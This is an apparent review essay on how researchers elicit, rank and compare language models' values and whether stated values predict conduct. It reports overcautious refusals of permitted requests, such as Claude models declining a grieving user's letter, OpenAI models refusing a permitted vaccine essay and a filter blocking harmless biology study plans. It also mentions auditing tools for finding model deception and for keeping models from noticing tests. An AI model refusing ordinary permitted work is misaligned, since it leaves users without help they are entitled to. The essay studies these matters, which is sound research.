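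Claude models refused most often but usually explained why, while o3 was the most likely to refuse outright. Grok 4 was most often an outlier, with a score at least four points away from those of nine or more other models. For instance, it told an undecided voter to choose Kamala Harris. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came second for the opposite reason, as it declined requests that most other models accepted. It and two other Claude models refused to write a grieving user a letter in the voice of the user's late father.

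In a summary for Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a list of values drawn from Claude's conversations favours those Claude expresses strongly, and that relying mainly on Claude models as judges may add bias. Either problem could affect the finding that Claude stands out for ethical responsibility. Rescoring a few thousand answers with judges from other companies would be a simple way to check for bias from the judges.

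### Gaps in a written specification

For the specification test, Zhang and colleagues used OpenAI's Model Spec, which they describe as the only detailed specification public at the time. Anthropic has since released a constitution for Claude. *Thoughts on Claude's Constitution* (2026), by a member of OpenAI's alignment team, describes it as similar in size to the Model Spec but quite different in kind. The test could therefore now be repeated on a second document.

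For 1,000 requests from each of three sets, three judge models checked the answers of all five OpenAI models against the full specification. The judges decided by majority vote, and an answer counted as failing if they found it non-compliant or ambiguous.

| Result for the five OpenAI models | All requests | High disagreement among all twelve models | High disagreement among OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|---|
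| All five pass | 76.1% | 39.3% | 17.9% |
| Some pass and some fail | 22.8% | 57.1% | 77.0% |
| All five fail | 1.1% | 3.6% | 5.1% |

Zhang and colleagues focus on the last row. If five models answer differently and all fail, the specification may leave no acceptable answer. They found examples in which its instruction to assume good intentions conflicts with safety rules that point towards refusal. In another example, about charging poorer regions less, one answer stressed fairness and the other stressed the market, and both broke the rule to take an objective point of view.

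The middle row is much larger, however. In 77% of the requests that divided OpenAI's models, at least one model gave a passing answer, so the specification did allow one. Those cases suggest uneven training more than contradictory rules. Sensitive requests could also raise both disagreement and failures without any fault in the specification. The judges agreed only moderately, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.42 (like Cohen's kappa, but for more than two judges). Zhang and colleagues plausibly treat these disagreements as a sign of unclear rules, but the judges may also have made mistakes.

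Filtering for disagreement misses faults that all the models share. For example, all five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although under the specification they should present views from across the range of opinion. Zhang and colleagues found this case by looking for failures on requests where the models disagreed little.

### Ranking 3,302 values for each model

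A post on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, used the 43,960 requests to rank values within each model. Tim, in *Brief Explorations in LLM Value Rankings*, treats every request as a contest between two values, which the value with the higher score wins. He then fits a Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of turning contests into a ranking:

P(A beats B) = 1 / ( 1 + exp( −(θ_A − θ_B + b) ) )

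θ is the strength of a value and b allows for the slant of the request. For Grok 4, "dramatic craft" has a strength of 3.69 and "narrative restraint" −3.41, which gives dramatic craft a 99.9% chance of winning on an unslanted request. For GPT-4.1 mini the strengths are 1.71 and −0.02, and the chance is 85%.

Tim tested the rankings by fitting them to 90% of the requests and predicting the rest, repeating this 50 times. Accuracy was 88.1% for Grok 4 and 85.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only 62.6% for o3 and 62.4% for o4-mini. Guessing would give 50%. A single ranking therefore describes some models fairly well and others poorly.

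Each value appears in only about 27 requests on average, and most of the 5.4 million possible pairs never appear. The ranking fills in the missing pairs by assuming that a model that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C, whatever the situation. Tim warns that this assumption may not hold.

Another difficulty is that some apparent preferences may come from refusals. In one example from the post, a volunteer on a cold case asks how investigators recover deleted files, a request meant to set "legal justice" against "experience sharing". Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to give technical advice and scored 2 for legal justice and 0 for experience sharing. This counts as a preference for legal justice, although the model did little for either value.

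Tim also reports that the rankings of Claude and Grok are negatively correlated. The way requests were selected may have contributed to this, because the data contain only requests that divided the twelve models, and Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were the two most frequent outliers. Repeating the ranking on a random sample of all 410,000 requests would show how much of the negative correlation remains.

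To see whether the rankings held in longer conversations, Tim had an AI agent probe four models on 20 pairs of values, with four conversations per pair, for about $150. Each model tended to favour the value its ranking predicted, though GPT-4.1 mini did so less reliably. He had chosen models with predictable rankings and pairs with large gaps, so the result is probably close to a best case. In a separate test, rewording borderline requests to appeal to a model's preferred values generally did not make the model less likely to refuse.

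### Agents that question one model over several turns

The agent in Tim's test came from Anthropic's *Petri* (2025), an open-source tool that uses three models. A researcher writes a short instruction describing what to look for. An auditor model then plays the user, invents any documents or software the scenario needs, and talks to the target model. The auditor can also rewind the conversation and try a different message. Finally, a judge model scores the transcript.

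Most of the instructions supplied with Petri are meant for finding misconduct such as deception, but the tool can also test character. *Gemma Needs Help* (2026) used it to study emotional reactions. In about 50 conversations with each model, an auditor spent up to 20 turns trying to provoke frustration, for example by repeatedly misunderstanding the target or changing its demands. A single question cannot show whether a model's composure, or its commitment to a value, lasts under that kind of pressure.

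Rewinding to try another message resembles AdAEM's refinement step, but Petri's auditor is closer to DeNEVIL because it adapts to one target and doesn't look for differences between models. All the models in AdAEM eventually answer the same question, whereas two models that start from the same Petri instruction can end up in quite different conversations, so a gap between their scores may come partly from the auditor. According to Anthropic, early auditors sometimes gave up after one refusal and sometimes badgered the target. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) reports that the information an auditor receives can also affect what it elicits.

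Anthropic averaged over some of this variation by using five models as auditors and the same five as judges. With 111 instructions, that produced 555 conversations and 2,775 scores for each target. As a judge, GPT-5 tended to rate OpenAI's models more leniently than the other judges did. When a judge scored the same transcripts twice, the correlation between the two sets of scores was typically 0.75 to 0.85.

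Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios, along with measures to stop models from noticing that they are being tested. Anthropic later passed Petri to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit. With the first release, Anthropic had found that models were poor at inventing realistic scenarios from scratch but good at varying scenarios written by people. If that still holds, a search for questions, such as AdAEM's, depends heavily on its starting topics.

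### Calls, coverage and control

Bulk generation takes few model calls per question written but many per question kept. The project took about 5.9 million calls, most of them for answers, assuming that the twelve models each answered all 410,000 requests once, one call produced the scales for each value pair, and one call scored all twelve answers to a request. That is about 14 calls for each request, but about 135 for each of the 43,960 in the final set. AdAEM needed roughly 75 calls for each question it kept, with nine models instead of twelve, although it didn't require a fixed level of disagreement.

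An audit uses more compute for each comparison. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) limits the auditor to 30 turns, so a single conversation with one model can take about 60 calls, and the later calls have to include everything said so far.

Bulk generation covers more topics, because each new pair of values starts a new request and the program isn't drawn towards topics that have already worked. But 300,000 is a high estimate of the number of distinct requests. In one pair that the analysis treated as distinct, both users are parents deciding whether to accept a start-up job with 70 to 80 hours of work a week. Zhang and colleagues estimate that at least 150,000 requests differ in topic or in the user's opinion. Dangerous subjects are under-represented because the generating models refused to write many of the requests about them.

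Starting from pairs also lets researchers choose which values to test, whereas with AdAEM they learn which values the questions bring up only afterwards. Choosing pairs at random makes poor use of this control because many pairs don't naturally conflict. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* instead uses 12 opposing pairs from Schwartz's circle, with three scenarios written for each, one public, one professional and one personal. A language model turned these scenarios into 1,440 questions. Each pair has 120 questions, enough to measure a preference directly, but the results cover only 36 basic situations.

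### Selection and the causes of a disagreement

Keeping only the requests on which the models disagree exaggerates their differences, as it does in AdAEM. But bulk generation selects once, while an iterative search builds new questions on those that scored well, so a repeatable classifier error has more chances to affect the result. A bulk project also has the requests it rejected, and a random sample of them shows how the models compare before selection. Zhang and colleagues used such a sample to test the specification but not to compare the models' values.

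Filtering on the questions themselves avoids the problem. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) used a panel of language models to keep only scenarios in which two values clearly conflicted, both sides were about equally defensible, and the wording favoured neither. Some of these scenarios will fail to separate any models, but because they weren't selected for disagreement between particular models, the proportion that do separate models is itself a finding.

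Neither approach shows by itself why two models disagree. Zhang and colleagues could narrow down the causes by comparing models that share a specification. After they removed similar requests, o3 and o4-mini differed by at least three points on 21,953 of those remaining, so sharing a specification did not make the models agree on these requests. Claude 4 Opus and Claude 4 Sonnet differed on 9,245. On biological topics, the main reason was a separate safety filter on Opus, which blocked harmless requests such as one for a study plan in synthetic biology. Through an API, such a block looks like a refusal by the model and would be scored as one of the model's priorities.

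Iterative search produces successive versions of a question that differ only slightly, so if two models give similar answers about overtime but different answers about 70-hour weeks, the change in wording suggests what divides them. Its developers have made little use of this advantage. Bulk generation allows such comparisons only through its slanted rewrites, which change the user's attitude more than the facts of the case.

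### A comparison at equal budget

The AdAEM preprint appeared five months before the work by Zhang and colleagues, and neither compares the two approaches. It is unclear whether anyone has since compared them at an equal budget.

By a rough calculation, 100,000 calls produce about 2,000 refined questions, at about 49 calls each. Writing a question once, collecting answers from the same nine models and labelling each answer takes 19 calls, so 100,000 calls produce about 5,300 unrefined questions. The bulk method could therefore discard the lowest-scoring three fifths of its questions and still have as many left. If the scores follow a bell curve and contain no measurement error, the remaining questions average about one standard deviation above the mean, and refinement is worthwhile only if it improves a typical question by more than that. Because single answers are noisy, some of the remaining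 questions will have scored high by chance, so the improvement needed is smaller.

A fair study would give both methods the same starting topics, writing model and number of calls, then collect several new answers to every question they kept. It should include models that were not used to select the questions and a classifier that neither method had used. The main result would be the number of distinct questions that still divide the models, counting near-copies once, along with the range of values those questions cover. A third group of questions, rewritten without feedback from the answers, would provide the control that AdAEM's own tests lacked.

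## Whether elicited answers predict what models do

A question can reliably separate two models but reveal only how they talk about a contested issue. Suppose model A defends 70-hour weeks by appealing to achievement, and model B opposes them by appealing to security. A hospital that wants a model to draw up its rotas needs to know whether A would give nurses longer shifts than B, and it can't tell that from their opinions. Economists distinguish stated preferences (what people say they prefer) from revealed preferences (what their choices imply), and *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies this distinction to language models. Duan and colleagues made a similar distinction in DeNEVIL when they argued for reading values from stories. AdAEM's short written opinions are closer to stated preferences.

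### Questionnaire answers against choices

*Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) took 3,000 Reddit requests for advice on work, money, education, relationships and ethics. GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5 wrote possible actions for each request, one for each of the ten Schwartz values, and the team arranged these actions into 15,000 four-option questions. Ten models, five American and five Chinese, answered the questions and filled in the 40-item Portrait Values Questionnaire. The analysis also covered 47 people, who filled in the questionnaire and each answered a little over 100 of the questions.

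Each model then had one profile from the questionnaire and one from how often it chose each value. The two profiles correlated at only 0.32 on average, compared with 0.41 for people. These figures are imprecise because each correlation is calculated from ten values. With that few values, a single correlation of 0.32 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.4 to 0.8. Averaging over ten models adds little precision, because their choice profiles were almost identical, with correlations of 0.99 to 1.00 between every pair.

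That uniformity may come partly from how the options are written. In one dilemma, a mother is upset that her son's father plans to introduce the boy to his new partner without consulting her. One option is to insist on being consulted about all such plans, and another is to propose a meeting to clarify what the parents had agreed. The meeting is better advice under almost any set of values. If the options written to represent power usually sound overbearing, most respondents will avoid them whatever their values. People's average choices correlated with the models' at 0.99, which fits this explanation. Individual people differed from one another much more than the models did, but some of that spread is noise because each person answered so few questions.

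Huang and colleagues checked whether wording mattered by using five versions of each prompt. The questionnaire scores varied by 9.3% between versions (the standard deviation divided by the mean), and the choice frequencies by only 2.5%. Raising the temperature did not significantly change the choices of the four models they tested. The models also filled in the questionnaire in Chinese, and the results correlated with the English ones at 0.95 or more. The team did not translate the dilemmas, so the models' choices may depend on the language.

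For a search like AdAEM's, the models' near-identical choices matter more than the correlation of 0.32. A tool for comparing models would have to predict how their conduct differs, and in this study it differed little overall. But models with similar totals can still differ on individual questions. Two models could each choose security 12% of the time but in different dilemmas, and a search could look for those dilemmas.

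### Stated values against advice

A questionnaire covers values in general, whereas a choice concerns one situation. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* removes this mismatch by using the same situation for both. For each of 4,941 requests for advice, a model first rated whether the advice should encourage, discourage or stay neutral on each Schwartz value. It then wrote the advice, once directly and once after four steps of reasoning, and a judge model labelled the values in each version.

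The table gives the macro-F1 for 500 requests that all four models answered. This score measures how well the advice matches the stated values, averaged over the three labels. A perfect match scores 1.

| Model | Direct advice | Advice after reasoning | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

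Reasoning made the match worse in three of the four models. The low scores overstate the mismatch, because ordinary advice can't draw on every value a model endorses and the score counts an unmentioned value as neutral. A model that endorses five values and bases sensible advice on two of them therefore loses marks for the other three. By a separate distance measure, GPT-4o's direct advice differed from its stated values by a total of about 3.4 steps across the ten values, where a step is, for example, from "encourage" to "neutral".

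GPT-4o often brought up power, achievement and stimulation while reasoning and then left them out of its advice. It was more likely to keep security and universalism. AdAEM prompts models for reasons, so it might give a model a high score for achievement even though users rarely see that value in its advice.

### Longer answers and step-by-step reasoning

AdAEM also fixes the number of reasons at three. Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, tested whether the length of an answer affects the values in it. They gave small models from five families 1,360 everyday dilemmas. Each model chose between two actions and, separately, wrote 5, 10 or 20 arguments, starting with those for the values it preferred most. Nair and Wang inferred preferences among 301 values from the choices and from the order of the arguments.

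The preferences from short and long answers correlated only weakly. Some of this may be due to the scoring, which used TrueSkill for the choices and position in the text for the arguments. But profiles from 5 arguments also agreed only weakly with those from 10 or 20, which were scored the same way. Profiles from different lengths agreed even less on survey questions about subjects such as crime and automation, which are closer to AdAEM's questions than everyday dilemmas are. None of the models tested had more than 9 billion parameters, and larger ones may be more consistent.

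Anyone using AdAEM could repeat a few hundred questions with one, three and ten reasons, mainly to see whether the order of the models changes.

Reasoning before answering can also shift a model's profile. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured this with survey items in *Do LLMs Have Values?*. On average, step-by-step reasoning raised models' scores for hedonism by 0.056 and achievement by 0.047, and lowered their scores for power by 0.014. These shifts look small compared with the paper's average distance of 0.53 between human profiles, although individual models may have shifted more than the average.

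Zhang and colleagues also found that reasoning made the models respond 10% to 14% less to economic conditions, social norms and hierarchy described in the prompt, but 13% more to risk. (The paper describes the overall drop, from 1.58 to 1.39, as 8%, but it is 12%.) A search that compares reasoning models with chat models may therefore find questions about danger on which the two differ mainly because one of them reasons first. Running the same model with reasoning switched on and off would show how much of the difference comes from reasoning. The survey items asked for ratings, so the effect on written opinions could differ.

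### Unprompted values and values on instruction

AdAEM's priming test showed that scores follow an instruction to express a value. In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) examined whether open models express values internally in the same way when instructed to as when unprompted. They collected replies to 26,334 queries from real conversations, with and without an instruction to prioritise a value. For each condition, they averaged the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) over replies that expressed the value, and subtracted the average over replies that did not. The difference is a direction in the model's internal space, and adding it to the activations makes the model express the value more.

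The prompted and unprompted directions overlapped only partly. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, adding the unprompted direction raised scores on a six-point questionnaire by an average of 1.74 points, and adding the prompted one by 2.21. When Han and colleagues removed the overlap, the gains fell to 0.47 and 1.62. An instruction therefore adds much that is absent when the model expresses the value unprompted. Much of this addition was similar for all ten values, and strengthening it also made the model better at following some unrelated instructions, such as using a specified gender in a translation. So the priming test may have measured instruction-following as well as values.

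Word choice also differed. When the researchers strengthened achievement with the prompted direction, frequent words included "achievement", "growth" and "goals". With the unprompted direction, they included "work", "project" and "high". A classifier that does well on primed answers may miss the same value in ordinary answers, which are the ones it would have to classify during a search.

Other results from the same study support reading values from text. The parts common to both directions roughly reproduced Schwartz's circle of values. Adding the power direction raised the model's scores for power-seeking and violations on MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of text-based games, and adding the benevolence direction lowered both. At least in this small model, something that affects how values appear in text also affects choices in a game. Checking this for a commercial model would require access to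 its weights.

### Why opinions and choices may differ

A gap between a model's stated values and its choices has at least three possible explanations: the classifier mislabels the text, the model's values depend on context, or its stated values do not guide its actions.

Misreading by the judge probably explains part of the gap in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*. The judge agreed with human annotators at a Cohen's kappa of about 0.62, while two annotators agreed with each other at 0.81. If the three labels were equally common, a kappa of 0.62 would mean that the judge was right about 75% of the time, so even advice that matched the stated values perfectly would score only about 0.75. By this rough calculation, misreading could account for nearly half of the difference between GPT-4o's score of 0.45 and a perfect score. Misreading is less likely to explain the gap in *Knowing But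 Not Doing*, where every option had its value label in advance and experts matched values to options correctly 91.3% of the time.

Context seems to matter more there. The models' choices in dilemmas about relationships and ethics formed one cluster, and those about work, money and education formed another. An average over all five subjects would describe neither cluster well. A search can allow for this by drawing its questions from the area where people will use the model.

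A study that shows professed values fail to guide action would have to hold the situation fixed, label the values reliably and observe an actual choice. Dong, Feng and colleagues (2026) came close in *Agent-ValueBench*. They gave four models the same items as multiple-choice questions and as tasks for agents, which are models that act through software tools. The value profiles differed clearly between the two formats. However, a judge model scored the agents' actions and may have misread them. The benchmark's wider results also show that the software connecting a model to its tools affects the values its actions express, so the change in context could also explain the difference.

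*Value Leakage* (2026) reports a closer link between what models say and what they do. Researchers asked models to rate how much they liked the idea of a donation to various recipients, then told them to send each recipient a small amount of bitcoin and counted the attempts. Ratings and attempts correlated at 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. All the models refused to pay a charity described as linked to Hamas, which may have raised the correlations if the calculation included that charity. Even so, these results make it likely that stated preferences have at least some connection to conduct.

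### Comparing expression without predicting conduct

Defenders of elicitation can reply that comparing models requires only stable differences in what they express, and that predicting what they do is a further claim. Some users care only about the text. For example, a school that wants a model to help teach civics should care which considerations the model raises about taxes or protest, because pupils will read them, but the school doesn't need to know what the model would do with a budget.

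This is a reasonable defence, and the two claims need separate evidence because preferences can be very consistent in one format without carrying over to another. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), for example, rankings fitted to seven models' choices between pairs of outcomes predicted further choices of the same kind with 94.4% accuracy on average, yet the paper's subtitle refers to "A Utility-Behavior Gap".

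The defence still requires stable differences, and AdAEM has not shown that they persist when the number of reasons or the wording of the question changes. The defence also limits what a score means. From a high win rate for security, the school could learn that the model mentions security more often than the models it was compared with, but a hospital could not infer that the model would draw up safer rotas.

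### A forecast on unseen tasks

Whether elicited answers predict what models do can be tested by forecasting choices from the answers and checking the forecasts against the models' actual choices. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) describes such a forecast for simple games. The researchers estimated models' preferences about payoffs, inequality and the environment from elicitation answers alone, then predicted outcomes in the final round, where no later moves could influence a choice. The most consistent error concerned the models' own payoffs. Nobody appears to have tried this with questions found by search.

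*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) shows which controls are needed when testing whether models' answers predict their behaviour. Models predicted their own behaviour in nine evaluations, including one that measured how often they abandoned a correct answer when a user objected. Their predictions correlated with their actual behaviour at 0.04, or 0.09 when the question presented the choice as a conflict between the model's stated values. The average behaviour of other models correlated at 0.53, without asking the tested model anything. When models saw the exact test items, the correlation for their predictions rose to 0.24, but asking them the same question about AI agents in general worked just as well (0.28).

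AdAEM elicits opinions on issues, not predictions of the model's own behaviour, so these results do not refute it. But they show that a forecast can look successful just because most models behave alike. Blandfort and Pawar cite five studies in which stated preferences or values predicted behaviour in particular settings, and four that found gaps between the two. They note that both groups of studies lacked a baseline prediction made without information about the model under test.

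A test for searched questions could go as follows:

1. Ten models that played no part in the search answer 500 searched questions and 500 generic ones, which gives each model two profiles.
2. The researchers write 200 tasks on other topics, each of which forces a choice between two values. A program records the choice directly, such as whether a scheduling agent assigns an extra shift, so the test needs no value classifier at this stage.
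3. They use half the tasks to learn how profiles relate to choices, then fix the method and publish forecasts for the other half.
4. Each model performs every task 20 times.

The forecasts should concern how a model differs from the others:

d_it = c_it − (1/(K − 1)) Σ_{j≠i} c_jt

Here c_it is the share of runs in which model i chooses a given side of task t, and K is the number of models. If model A assigns the extra shift in 70% of its runs and the other nine assign it in 50% on average, d is 20 percentage points. Subtracting the average removes the behaviour the models share.

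Random variation limits how well any forecast can do. If the true differences between models have a standard deviation of 10 points, then with 20 runs per task even a perfect forecast would correlate with the results at only about 0.65. The differences could also be too small to predict. Dong and colleagues found that the average scores of 14 models acting as agents ranged only from 5.94 to 6.27 on one list of moral values. The researchers should use the first half of the tasks to estimate how much the models differ, because a failed forecast means little if the models all act alike.

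As a further control, the researchers would repeat the forecasts after shuffling the profiles among the models. If the shuffled profiles did equally well, the real ones would contain nothing useful about individual models. If the real profiles did better, elicited answers would help predict conduct. The search would be worth running for this purpose only if its questions gave clearly better forecasts than generic ones.
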